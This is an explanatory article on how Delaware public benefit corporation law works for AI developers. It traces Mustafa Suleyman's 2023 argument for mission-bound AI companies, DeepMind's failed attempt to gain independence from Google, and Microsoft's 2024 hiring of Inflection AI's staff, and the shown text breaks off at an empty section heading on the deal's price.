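# Public benefit corporations in AI: the 2023 case for them, and what happened at Inflection, OpenAI and Anthropic

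## What is a public benefit corporation, and what does the law require of it?

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that its directors must weigh alongside the shareholders' financial interests. Founders file the charter, legally called the certificate of incorporation, with the state. It sets the company's purpose, its classes of shares and the votes each class carries. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, created its version of the PBC in 2013. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, now run their businesses through Delaware PBCs. Inflection AI, a start-up that lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024, was also a PBC.

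The public benefit corporation appeals to AI founders who fear that a company with investors will eventually do whatever earns the most. How well it guards against that depends on what the eight short sections of its statute add to ordinary corporate law.

### The ordinary corporation

In an ordinary Delaware corporation, shareholders elect a board, which manages the business or oversees the executives who do. Shareholders vote on only a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the charter. *The Delaware Way*, an official state guide to Delaware corporate law, lists the corporation and its stockholders as those to whom directors owe duties of loyalty and care. It does not list employees, customers or the general public.

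Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation must try to maximise its long-term value for stockholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, trace this standard to decisions of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes. In one of them, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the directors should also consider the harm Meta does to the wider economy, since most investors have diversified portfolios. The court dismissed the suit because Meta's directors serve the stockholders as owners of Meta.

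In practice, directors have a good deal of room to give up profit. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess directors who informed themselves, had no personal stake and acted in good faith, unless the company got essentially nothing in return, which the law calls waste. A board that pays for safety research or turns down a lucrative contract can nearly always defend the choice as good for the company's reputation or long-run value, without having to prove that the benefit exceeds the cost.

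That freedom has two limits. First, directors may not openly run the company for somebody else's benefit at the stockholders' expense. In 2010 the Court of Chancery struck down a takeover defence at the classified-ads company craigslist, whose two controlling shareholders had adopted it to keep the site a community service regardless of what their co-owner eBay wanted. Second, since the *Revlon* case of 1986, directors selling control of a company have had to seek the best price reasonably available, and courts review their conduct more closely. This makes it hard for a founder to turn down a high bid from a careless buyer when the company is being sold.

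### The named benefit and the balancing duty

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, sections 361 to 368 of the General Corporation Law, applies the rules for ordinary corporations to PBCs, with a few additions and replacements.

Section 362 requires the charter to identify one or more specific public benefits and to state in its heading that the company is a PBC. It defines a public benefit very broadly, as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders in their role as stockholders. The statute's examples, which are not exhaustive, include artistic, religious, scientific and technological effects. Founders write the benefit themselves, and no official judges whether it is ambitious enough or precise enough to measure. A PBC must also aim to operate in a "responsible and sustainable manner", a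 phrase that the subchapter does not define.

The central provision is section 365(a), the balancing duty. The board must run the company in a way that balances three things:

- the stockholders' pecuniary (that is, financial) interests
- the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects
- the public benefit in the charter

The section doesn't weight or rank the three, or set a minimum for any of them. A board can therefore lean heavily towards either profit or the mission and still claim to have balanced all three.

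Lawyers disagree about whether a company needs the PBC statute in order to pursue other goals alongside profit. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware Chancery Weighs In on Maximizing Shareholder Value* (2024) argues that the existence of the PBC does not mean ordinary corporations are barred from writing another purpose into their charters. It reads Vice Chancellor Travis Laster's opinions as treating the duty to shareholders as a default that the parties can change, and notes that British company law offers both routes. The question matters less to a company that can avoid it by electing PBC status.

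### How the statute protects directors

Under Section 365(b), a PBC director owes no duty to anyone merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. A charter that promises safe AI for humanity therefore gives the public no legal claim against the board.

The same subsection protects directors against stockholder claims. A director who makes a balancing decision has met all fiduciary duties if the decision was informed, disinterested, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Greco and Guarnera describe this as a business judgment rule in statutory form.

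Section 365(c) adds two protections for directors. First, owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would do so in an ordinary company. This is generous to start-up founders who sit on the board and hold most of their wealth in the company's stock. Second, if a director has no conflict, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith, unless the charter provides otherwise. Delaware allows a charter to free directors from paying damages except for disloyalty, bad faith and a few similar wrongs. In a company with such a clause, a director who never balanced anything, but had no conflict, would owe no damages, and the plaintiffs could at most get a court order stopping or reversing the decision.

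The Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of PBC directors on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. No case law had dealt directly with PBCs in the thirteen years before that (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*).

Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) describes a case involving MPower Financing, a PBC that finances student loans. MPower needed cash by 31 January 2025 to stay within the terms of its debt. Two lenders that already owned about a quarter of its common stock offered a rescue of roughly $28 million, with the right to convert what MPower owed them into shares. Converting would give them nearly 85% of the company and cut the other shareholders' stake from 74.5% to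 15%. A committee of three directors hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, looked for other offers and approved the deal. Shareholders got no vote, and some sued, arguing that the committee had not searched hard enough for better terms.

Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case. He held that the *Revlon* duty to get the best price does not bind the directors of a PBC, because it would contradict their balancing duty. He left open whether a court could still review whether the directors had balanced reasonably, since section 365(b) was enough to decide the case. The shareholders had conceded that the committee members were disinterested. To show that the committee was uninformed, they needed to allege that it had failed to inform itself about all three interests, but they had complained only about price. Cook interpreted a decision that no sensible person would approve to mean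 waste, and he found none because MPower had received money it badly needed.

This is a hard test for a plaintiff to pass. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm that advises PBC boards, notes that on this reasoning a director might avoid liability by showing attention to any one of the three interests, though it tells boards to consider and document all three. The firm also thinks the ruling supports the idea of the PBC as a "sweet pill", a play on the "poison pill" that boards use against hostile bidders. Directors of a PBC may refuse the highest bidder if that bidder does not care about the mission.

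*Drakes Landing* is still weak evidence on what happens to a board that puts the price above the mission, which is the question that interests people who worry about AI. MPower's shareholders wanted a better price. The complaint used the words "public benefit" once, to describe the type of company, and nobody argued that MPower had let its students down. The ruling clearly permits boards to put the mission above the price, but the court did not have to consider the reverse.

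### Reports, and who may sue

Section 366 requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, facts that bear on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did, so the board judges the company by standards it chose itself. The law does not require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, but the company's charter or bylaws may. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020) lists these among the less onerous features of the Delaware law.

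Only shareholders can enforce a PBC's balancing duty, and they need a minimum stake to sue. In an ordinary corporation, a shareholder with a trivial stake can bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf against its own directors. Open Casebook's *Public Benefit Corporations* notes that section 327, the general rule on such suits, sets no minimum holding. For suits to enforce the balancing duty, section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own, individually or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day the suit begins. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is the lesser of 2% of the shares or stock worth $2 million.

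If a private PBC is worth $10 billion and all its shares have the same value, shareholders need to hold $200 million of stock between them, or 2%, to file suit. If the company lists on an exchange and its value does not change, the threshold drops to $2 million, or 0.02%. At a value of $500 billion, the threshold would be $10 billion for a private company and still $2 million for a listed one. The 2% threshold applies to a listed company only if its market value is below $100 million, where 2% is less than $2 million. Listing therefore lets many more people sue, though they still have to overcome section 365(b).

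The original text provided that holders of 2% "may maintain a derivative lawsuit", which left some doubt about whether a smaller holder could bring another kind of suit. The present wording, which dates from 2020, covers every type of action, including individual and derivative ones.

No one else can sue a board for neglecting the mission, including customers, neighbours, employees without stock, and the people the charter names as beneficiaries. The subchapter gives the state attorney general no enforcement role either. That leaves only investors, who in a private company have a great deal of money at stake in its profits. Some may care enough about the mission to sue, but their financial stake makes them an odd group to rely on.

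### Adopting and dropping the status

Founders can set up a company as a PBC from the start. Converting an existing company to a PBC, or a PBC back to an ordinary company, takes a shareholder vote. Delaware has made both changes easier since its General Assembly created the form in 2013 with *Chapter 122*.

| From | Vote to adopt PBC status | Vote to drop it |
|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | 90% of each class of stock, voting or not | Two-thirds of each class, voting or not |
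| 2015 | Two-thirds of the voting stock | Two-thirds of the voting stock |
| July 2020 | Majority of the voting stock | Majority of the voting stock |

The middle step was part of a package of amendments that Delaware's governor signed on 24 June 2015, summarised in Williams (2015), *Amendments to the DGCL*. The last step came with the Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 256*, which took effect on 16 July 2020. It removed the special votes from section 363, so the ordinary rule for charter amendments now applies, under which the board proposes the change and a majority of the outstanding voting stock approves it. According to the synopsis of the Delaware House of Representatives' *House Bill No. 341* (2020), the bill that became Chapter 256, the drop from two-thirds to a majority applies both to companies becoming PBCs and to PBCs becoming conventional companies, including through mergers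 that turn PBC shares into shares of a conventional company.

The 2020 act also removed appraisal rights for shareholders who had not voted for conversion to a PBC. Appraisal lets a dissenter ask the court to set a fair value for the shares and make the company pay it, which can make conversion expensive. Goodwin welcomed the amendments for making Delaware the friendliest state for companies that want to form or convert into a PBC. The amendments also made Delaware friendlier to companies that want to stop being PBCs. A founder who dislikes this can make leaving harder, since section 102(b)(4) lets a company's charter require a larger vote than the law does for any corporate action.

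These rules still apply. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) lists changes to three sections of the law, none of them in the PBC subchapter.

### B Corps and nonprofits

People often confuse PBCs with certified B Corps. B Lab, a private nonprofit, certifies companies that meet its social and environmental standards, and it can revoke the certification. It expects these companies to write the interests of people other than shareholders into their governing documents, and becoming a PBC is one way to do so. The law does not require a PBC to be certified by B Lab or anyone else, though section 366(c) allows a PBC's charter to require certification.

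A nonprofit differs more from a PBC. It has no shareholders and cannot pay its surplus to owners. Its directors must serve its charitable purpose without balancing it against investors' interests, and the state attorney general can generally go to court if they don't. Nonprofits also get tax relief. Independent Sector's *State laws for charitable organizations* (2016) notes, for example, that Delaware exempts the property of certain nonprofits, including hospitals, from local property tax. PBC status carries no tax exemption. What remains of section 363 bars a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a PBC.

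### What the status leaves to the board's electors

Suppose an AI company has finished a new model and its board is considering whether to hold it back for six months of safety testing, at a cost of $1 billion in lost sales. The directors of an ordinary corporation may do this if they believe the delay will protect the company's value, perhaps by avoiding lawsuits or a scandal. The directors of a PBC with safety in its charter may delay the release even if they expect the company never to recover the money.

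The directors may also release the model on schedule. Section 365(b) protects the release as fully as it would a delay, provided they have looked into the danger to the public, have no conflict of interest and make a choice that is not absurd. The law requires them to take the public benefit into account, set objectives for it and report on it every two years, but it does not require them to decide in its favor.

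The decision depends on who the directors are. Shareholders elect the directors of a PBC, as they do in any other corporation, unless the charter provides otherwise. Investors who dislike the delay can elect directors who will weigh the interests differently, and the new board would be acting just as lawfully as the old one.

A charter can let a trust or a nonprofit elect some or all of the board, for example by giving it a special voting share with little or no claim on profits. A trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, and a nonprofit appoints the board of OpenAI's PBC. General corporate law allows these arrangements, so an ordinary company could adopt them without becoming a PBC, and nothing in sections 361 to 368 requires a PBC to have them.

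## Why did Mustafa Suleyman argue in 2023 for AI companies with a legal purpose beyond profit?

In September 2023 Mustafa Suleyman published *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar. The book proposes ten steps for keeping technologies such as AI and synthetic biology under control. One is for companies to build a social purpose into their legal structure alongside profit. Suleyman was then running Inflection AI, which he and his co-founders had set up as a public benefit corporation. He had also co-founded the AI lab DeepMind in 2010, which Google bought in 2014. He had spent years trying to get Google to accept a similar arrangement for DeepMind, but failed.

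### Containment, and why it involves companies

Suleyman calls his goal "containment", meaning a set of technical, social and legal controls that together keep a powerful technology in human hands. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), an extract from the book, he compares these controls to guardrails that should in theory be strong enough to stop a runaway catastrophe.

Suleyman admits that containment looks close to impossible. Useful technologies have nearly always spread, and their inventors have had little say in what happened next. In a passage reprinted in *From the Page* (Rowe, 2025), he observes that Alan Turing could not have predicted social media, let alone altered its rise. He considers regulation essential but not enough, because governments prepare for the last threat, each wants to be ahead in the technology, and regulation leaves the financial rewards for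 building it in place. He therefore wants new incentives for everybody involved, including the companies.

Heuer (2024), in *AI and society*, lists Suleyman's ten steps beside an interview with him. They include a huge programme of technical safety research, audits of AI models, international treaties and a mass public movement. Suleyman also wants governments to use the concentrated supply of advanced chips to slow development. The step on companies is based on his claim that a sole focus on shareholder returns suits this technology badly. Hurt (2023), a software executive whose own company has a public purpose in its charter, approvingly quotes Suleyman's alternative, "figuring out ways to reconcile profit and social purpose in hybrid organizational structures".

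The case for giving AI companies a legal purpose beyond profit assumes that companies will build advanced AI, that the profit motive alone will make them neglect safety, that people who worry about AI should therefore build it themselves, and that the right legal form can hold those people to their aims.

### Do the premises hold?

The claim that companies would build advanced AI was easy to defend in 2023. Hurt quotes the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li saying that no American university could train a model like ChatGPT. Suleyman told Heuer that companies were building most of the leading systems, and that they respond to markets and shareholders. A government could in principle have built its own, but under the ten steps, governments are supposed to understand and regulate AI.

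Suleyman worries that containment sometimes requires a company to refuse to sell something. For example, a model might be able to coach a customer through making a dangerous pathogen. The company earns money from each customer, while the public bears most of the harm if one of them succeeds. Suleyman wants companies that can turn down such business.

An ordinary company's directors can usually do that too, as long as they can defend the choice as good for the company. A legal purpose matters only when directors expect that shareholders will never get the money back, so Suleyman's premise holds only if such cases are common or very serious. A few serious cases would be enough if advanced AI can do harm on the scale he fears.

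He also thought the people running AI companies were better than their predecessors in social media. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he said they had tried to follow the precautionary principle and had "all set up public benefit corporations" to experiment with incentives and governance. This was an exaggeration, since, as Axios pointed out, OpenAI was a nonprofit with a for-profit subsidiary and DeepMind was by then a unit of Google.

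### Should critics build it?

Suleyman believes that critics of AI do more good inside the industry than outside it. Hurt reports Suleyman's estimate that the top labs employed fewer than 400 safety researchers, about 1% of a field of more than 40,000 AI researchers. Suleyman wanted to require companies to spend a fixed share of their research budgets on safety, perhaps 20%, and to bring in moral philosophers, political scientists and anthropologists as well as engineers.

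Unlike hiring critics into existing labs, starting a new lab adds a competitor. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, raised this concern with Suleyman in *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*. In his book, Suleyman calls for ways to buy time, yet Inflection was building one of the world's largest supercomputers and expected to train models far larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Wiblin asked whether the company was speeding up the race that Suleyman wanted to slow.

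Suleyman thought the main danger was powerful models spreading to large numbers of people, and that a big training run at that scale was not dangerous in itself. He said the models would get built with or without him because the commercial and geopolitical incentives were so strong, and that taking part gave him influence. In July 2023, Inflection and six other companies had agreed to voluntary safety commitments with the White House. Suleyman promised to step back when necessary from certain capabilities, such as autonomy and AI that improves itself.

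The point about influence has some merit, since Suleyman's company was one of only seven. The claim that his participation made no difference is weaker. Even if somebody was bound to build these models eventually, another well-funded lab drives up the cost of chips and researchers and gives its rivals a reason to hurry. With so few leading developers, each can affect the pace. Suleyman's argument works better if his company would behave differently from the one that would otherwise take its place, so he needed some way to ensure that it did.

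At The Economic Club of New York (2023), Suleyman said that a public benefit corporation tries to reconcile returns to shareholders with a fiduciary responsibility for the company's mission, which at Inflection was safe and ethical AI. He added that the company would have to consider its effects on everyone, including people who never used its product.

Those people could not enforce this duty, and Suleyman said in the same answer that shareholder returns were "still our number one priority", which the statute permits. The form protects founders who want to give up profit for the mission, but it does not hold them to the mission if they change their minds. The arrangement Suleyman had sought at DeepMind would have done so.

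### The ethics board at DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for *The Economist*'s magazine *1843* based on 25 mostly anonymous sources. Hodson writes that the lab had plenty of cash and did not need to sell. Demis Hassabis, then its chief executive, spent much of 2013 negotiating a deal that would let DeepMind use Google's money and computing power without giving up control.

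DeepMind aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at any intellectual task. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that Suleyman proposed an ethics and safety board at the time of the sale because he thought a single corporation should not own and control AGI. He eventually wanted an international body representing many interests to decide what to do with AGI if anyone achieved it.

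Accounts of the board's powers differ widely. *Machine learning*, an article in *The Economist* from around the time of the sale, says the founders had asked for a board to consider the appropriate use of machine learning in Google's products, which sounds like an advisory committee. Hodson describes a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers drafted and both companies signed before the sale. Under it, the board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the lab created it. One of Hodson's sources said the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing against Google, and another said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement, and the members' names were not public.

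If Hodson's sources were right, Google had made a considerable concession by giving the founders a say over a technology that did not yet exist. But the concession did not protect the lab's existing work, as later events at its health business showed.

DeepMind set up a health division under Suleyman in February 2016. Its main product, Streams, was supposed to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse, and it needed confidential records from Britain's National Health Service. Suleyman appointed an Independent Review Panel of prominent people to oversee the work. He also wrote that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services.

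In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and five days later news broke that DeepMind's health division would join it. The partner hospitals got three days' notice. DeepMind said that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent, and that the change would not let Google use the data for other products. Hodson still thought that Suleyman's promise seemed to have been broken.

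The panel could not have stopped the move. One of its members, Mike Bracken, had already quit in December 2017 because he thought it was closer to window-dressing than oversight. Several people told Hodson that Bracken had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of a company's non-executive directors, and that Suleyman scoffed. A DeepMind spokesperson did not recall this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, defended it by saying that members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly.

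The episode supports Suleyman's view that good intentions need legal force if a parent company can reorganise the business at will. It also suggests that he was less keen on binding oversight when he was the person overseen, which is a reason to want rules that don't depend on the founder's enthusiasm.

### The "global interest company"

Suleyman and his co-founders spent years after the sale trying to write an ethics charter into DeepMind's legal structure. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that the plan was to spin the lab out of Google as a "global interest company", the founders' own name for it, since British law has no such category.

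The new company would have been limited by guarantee, a British legal form common among charities and clubs. It has members instead of shareholders, and each member promises to pay a small sum if the company fails. An independent board of trustees would have sat alongside the directors who ran the business, and the public would have seen more of the board's membership and reasoning. Alphabet, Google's parent company since 2015, would have remained the main funder in return for an exclusive licence to the technology, and Google would have kept the intellectual property at the core of its search business.

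DeepMind would have spent a large part of its profits on work that might take many years to pay off, such as carbon capture and nuclear fusion. It would also have been able to publish some of its breakthroughs for anyone to use.

These terms go much further than those of a public benefit corporation:

| | DeepMind's plan | Delaware PBC, unless its charter adds more |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | None; members in place of shareholders | Shareholders |
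| Oversight | Independent trustees in addition to a board of directors | A board that the shareholders elect |
| What the funder gets | An exclusive licence | Shares, with votes and a claim on profits |
| Use of profits | A large part for public projects | Whatever balance the board strikes |
| Openness | Some of the trustees' reasoning made public | A report to shareholders every two years |

The plan took away Alphabet's votes, so Alphabet could not have replaced the people in charge over a decision it disliked. As the lab's main funder, it would still have had a lot of influence. The trustees' independence would have depended on who appointed them, and the company's independence on who its members were, because members of such a company can vote to change its constitution.

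### How the talks ended

Google ended the negotiations in April 2021, and Parmy Olson reported this in *The Wall Street Journal* the following month. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, writes that the options included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofits. According to The Verge Today, the founders thought a single company should not control such powerful AI. Google replied that the idea made no sense given how much it had put into the lab.

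DeepMind's finances help explain Google's position. Hodson reports that DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, when it spent £200 million on staff and billed other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. Google had paid more than half a billion dollars for the lab and was still covering its losses, and the founders were asking it to give up ownership. Alphabet's shareholders would have had good reason to ask what they were getting for their money.

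Fudzilla reports that Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over. He also said that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its applications. Suleyman, who had moved from DeepMind to Google, was on it. Hodson's article described a very different board, on which all three founders reportedly had seats and whose members would control AGI. Google may have replaced that earlier board or run the two side by side, and the contract Hodson described may have been weaker than his sources believed.

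Suleyman's account is gentler than the press reports. In the book he says that the plan was too much for Google at the time, and that nobody found a solution that satisfied everyone. Newspapers reported more simply that DeepMind's founders asked for independence and its owner refused. Both accounts can be true, and they agree that DeepMind remained an ordinary part of Google without legal independence.

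Neither founder is a neutral source. Suleyman gives his side in *The Coming Wave*. Sebastian Mallaby's later history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, draws on extensive interviews with Hassabis, though Mallaby also spoke to critics and rivals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), where he is a fellow.

By the time the book came out, DeepMind had even less separation from its owner. In April 2023, Google DeepMind (2023) announced that the lab was merging with Google Brain, Google's other main AI group. Engineers told Fortune that the lab was still losing independence in 2026 (*How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026).

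### Suleyman's doubts

Suleyman told The Economic Club of New York that becoming a public benefit corporation "doesn't solve all the problems" and did not guarantee that Inflection would make the right decisions. He called it a step in the right direction and a sensible way for any company to operate.

His experience at Google also taught him why such structures fail. Shareholder capitalism works, he writes in the book, because it is simple and clear. Everyone knows whom the managers answer to, and anyone can measure how they are doing. A company with several purposes loses some of this clarity. If a lab delays a product for safety reasons and its revenue falls, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the managers acted responsibly or did a bad job.

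Suleyman told Heuer that the idea of companies responding to something besides profit was "incredibly difficult to push within established companies", which is a reason to start a new one, as he had done. Founders can write a new company's purpose into its charter before anyone has invested, whereas DeepMind's founders were asking Google to give up some control of a company it had already bought.

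DeepMind's founders did negotiate before the sale, when they could still have walked away. By Hodson's account, they won real concessions on AGI, but seven years later they had not secured independence. So timing was only part of the problem, because a lab that keeps needing money has to keep renegotiating with whoever supplies it.

### Money

The most obvious objection is that AI development costs too much for anyone but profit-seekers to fund. Imagining the Digital Future's *Capitalism limits the focus on AI's long-term impact on people* quotes a respondent to a November 2023 survey who thought the cost of training models would leave AI mostly in the hands of people "whose primary concern is profit". Suleyman's own forecast strengthens this objection. He told The Economic Club that each generation of models used about ten times as much computation as the one before, and that within five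 years developers would train models at least 10,000 times larger than GPT-4. Even if computation became a hundred times cheaper, a training run of that size would cost a hundred times as much as GPT-4's.

The best reply is that the company should be for-profit because it needs so much money. A nonprofit cannot sell shares, and few donors could pay for such a training run. A public benefit corporation can raise money from ordinary investors, who know from its charter that profit is not its only purpose. Founders can also keep a larger share of the votes than of the equity.

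The reply shows that a company with a mission can get started, but not that its founders can ignore their investors in the third or fourth funding round, when the company may not survive without them. DeepMind's plan addressed this problem, since it would have given the funder a licence but no votes. The funder turned it down, even though it was one of the richest companies in the world and its chief executive, Larry Page, sympathised with the lab for much of that time.

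### Competition

A careful company also has to compete with careless ones. Suppose two labs each have $1 billion to spend on research, and one follows Suleyman's advice and puts 20% of it into safety. The other can spend the full $1 billion on making its models more capable, 25% more than the careful lab's $800 million. If customers choose the more capable model, the careful lab loses revenue and has less to spend on everything, including safety. Its charter allows it to accept that loss but doesn't bind its rival.

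Marie-Josée Kravis, who interviewed Suleyman at The Economic Club, asked him whether the 20% figure was realistic in such a competitive industry. He answered that the spending should be compulsory and audited. In *Axios* he had praised the strict licensing of aircraft as a model for AI.

This is a good answer, but it depends on the law. If every lab has to spend a fifth of its budget on safety, doing so puts none of them at a competitive disadvantage, whether or not they would have chosen to. A company's purpose then matters mainly where the rules are missing or out of date, which could be often, given how slowly Suleyman expects regulators to move. He may also have hoped that a few responsible labs at the frontier would make strict rules easier to pass, because they could show that the rules were workable and would not lobby against them.

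Some safety work also pays for itself, because customers want models that are reliable and follow instructions. Competition doesn't prevent this work, but a company doesn't need a public purpose to do it.

### The shareholders' vote

The last objection is that a public benefit corporation's board and the holders of a majority of its voting stock can drop the status. A founder's purpose in the charter therefore lasts only as long as those shareholders tolerate it, and they are likely to change in a company that must keep selling shares to pay for computing power.

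Founders can make this harder by requiring a larger vote in the charter or by keeping a majority of the votes themselves. Even without these protections, dropping the status takes a formal vote on a document that the company has already shown to its staff, customers and regulators. A lab that recruits people by saying it puts safety first may lose some of them if it holds that vote. Hodson thought this kind of loyalty was one of Hassabis's main sources of power over Google, which would rather have had DeepMind's researchers work for it indirectly than lose them to Facebook or Apple.

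The founders' votes are a more doubtful safeguard, because they protect the mission from the investors but leave it dependent on the founders. Suleyman's plan for DeepMind dealt with that problem by putting trustees above the people who ran the company. The public benefit corporation, the form he recommended in 2023, allows such trustees but leaves the choice to the founders.

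## What was Inflection AI, and how did Microsoft take over its staff and technology?

Suleyman put his 2023 argument into practice at Inflection AI. He founded the company in March 2022 with Karén Simonyan, its chief scientist, and Reid Hoffman, an investor and LinkedIn co-founder who joined its board. Two years later, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and almost all of Inflection's staff, and paid to license its technology. Microsoft did not buy the company, which continued under new management.

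Much of the public record of the deal comes from *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in Britain. The CMA collected internal documents from both companies, but removed the sums of money and many of the parties' reasons before publication. Most of the prices come from journalists, who relied on unnamed sources and a leaked document.

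### Pi and the money behind it

Inflection's product was Pi, short for "personal intelligence", a free chatbot that the founders wanted people to use as a companion. Users could ask it for advice, talk through a problem or speak to it aloud. Inflection tuned its model for emotional intelligence, which the industry calls EQ, so that the answers were brief, friendly and supportive. Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan (2023) announced the first version in *An Inflection point*, a post dated 8 March 2023, though the CMA dates the release to May.

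Inflection trained its own models, which takes a great deal of computing power. With the chipmaker Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave, it built what it described as one of the largest computing clusters in the world. Its last model before the deal, Inflection-2.5, performed about as well as many competitors on general knowledge and accuracy, according to the CMA. Microsoft told the regulator that the model also cost less to train and run than some of the leading ones.

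Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 at a valuation of $4 billion. AIwire's *Pi* page lists Microsoft, Hoffman, Bill Gates and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the lead investors.

Microsoft had bought shares in Inflection in more than one funding round and had given it a line of credit. It also competed with Pi through its own chatbot, Copilot, and its large stake in OpenAI's business. Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and Inflection.

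### The wording of the public benefit

In the post that launched Pi, Inflection's founders wrote that they had made the company a public benefit corporation because AI had reached a moment when a safety-first approach mattered more than ever. The company's stated purpose was to use AI to "improve human well-being and productivity" through its products, while respecting individual freedoms, working for the common good, and bringing wide benefits to people now and in the future.

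The clause does not contain the word "safety", although Suleyman described the company's mission as safe and ethical AI. Directors could read safety into "human well-being" or the promise to future generations. They could also read the clause as describing a useful product that sells well, since companies market most business software as improving productivity. A board would therefore seldom have to choose between the public benefit and revenue.

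Suleyman and his colleagues were as cautious about the public benefit corporation as he was at The Economic Club. They called it a modest step and said it would help them keep their values in mind.

Inflection documented no governance structure beyond its PBC status. The founders' post mentions no trust, special voting share or safety board. According to the CMA, three founders led the company before the deal, as chief executive, chief scientist and board member.

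### A chatbot without a business

By early 2024 Inflection had a good model and very little income. Suleyman said in the week of the deal that the company had not found an effective business model, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million*. Pi was free, and Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for developing new models, because too few people used Pi.

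In the CMA's data on British web visits to 14 chatbots, Pi ranked tenth in February 2024, the month before the deal, with less than 5% of visits. ChatGPT had 60% to 70%, and Google's Gemini had 10% to 20%. Visits to Pi grew slightly between January and April, while visits to many of its competitors grew a lot. The exact shares are unreliable because the data exclude app use and Microsoft chose which 14 chatbots to include, but Pi was too far behind the leaders for this to matter much.

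The Dutch competition regulator, the ACM, called Pi a success and said its user base grew substantially in a short time (*European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*). This differs from the CMA's description, though both could be right if Pi grew quickly after its launch in 2023 and then stalled. But the CMA had monthly figures, whereas the ACM was explaining why it had wanted an investigation.

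Inflection had begun work on a second business, an "AI studio" that would supply models for companies to adapt to their own needs. The CMA heard that Inflection had considered shifting to business customers before the deal. Suleyman wanted something else, but the CMA redacted what it was. Inflection then decided that the Microsoft deal was the right choice because it allowed the company to make that shift. The CMA also heard that the deal let the team pursue its personal ambitions and keep working on consumer AI with Microsoft's money.

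On this account, the founder and the company wanted to go in different directions, and the deal let each do so. The account comes from people who took part in the deal and had reason to present it favorably.

### How the deal worked

The two companies had a letter of intent by 1 March 2024. Microsoft's board papers on the deal date from 12 March, and Microsoft announced the hiring on 19 March. Besides the job offers, the deal consisted of four agreements, all described by the CMA:

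- The waiver: for a fee, Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claims against Microsoft over the recruitment of the staff.
- The licence: Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive right to use Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the day of the agreement.
- The credit line: Microsoft increased the amount that Inflection could borrow and lifted restrictions on how it could spend the money.
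- The transition services: Microsoft agreed to lend Inflection a team of its own former employees for engineering support.

The waiver was a condition for everything else, including the job offers. Without it, Inflection or its other investors might have sued Microsoft, a shareholder and lender, for hiring away the company's staff. The licence also protected Microsoft by letting its new employees keep using what they had built without infringing Inflection's rights.

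Each employee who moved then resigned from Inflection and signed a new contract with Microsoft. Microsoft's offers did not depend on how many others accepted, and a few people stayed or went elsewhere. Bloomberg reported that most of the 70 employees moved, and the CMA says almost all did. So few engineers remained that Inflection needed Microsoft to lend some back.

Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters as part of the transaction. Bloomberg reported that Inflection was trying to offload capacity it no longer needed and wanted a partial refund from CoreWeave.

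Microsoft wanted Inflection's staff, but it told the CMA that it had no interest in buying the company outright because it already had Copilot and did not want a second chatbot, Pi's users or another brand. Fortune (2024) took the hiring as a sign that Microsoft was trying to rely less on OpenAI, in which it had invested $13 billion. Suleyman became chief executive of a new organisation, Microsoft AI, which runs Copilot and other consumer products, and Simonyan became its chief scientist.

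Inflection kept its name, its chatbot Pi, its models and the right to license those models to anyone else. Because Microsoft did not buy the company, the deal did not change Inflection's charter or PBC status.

### The price

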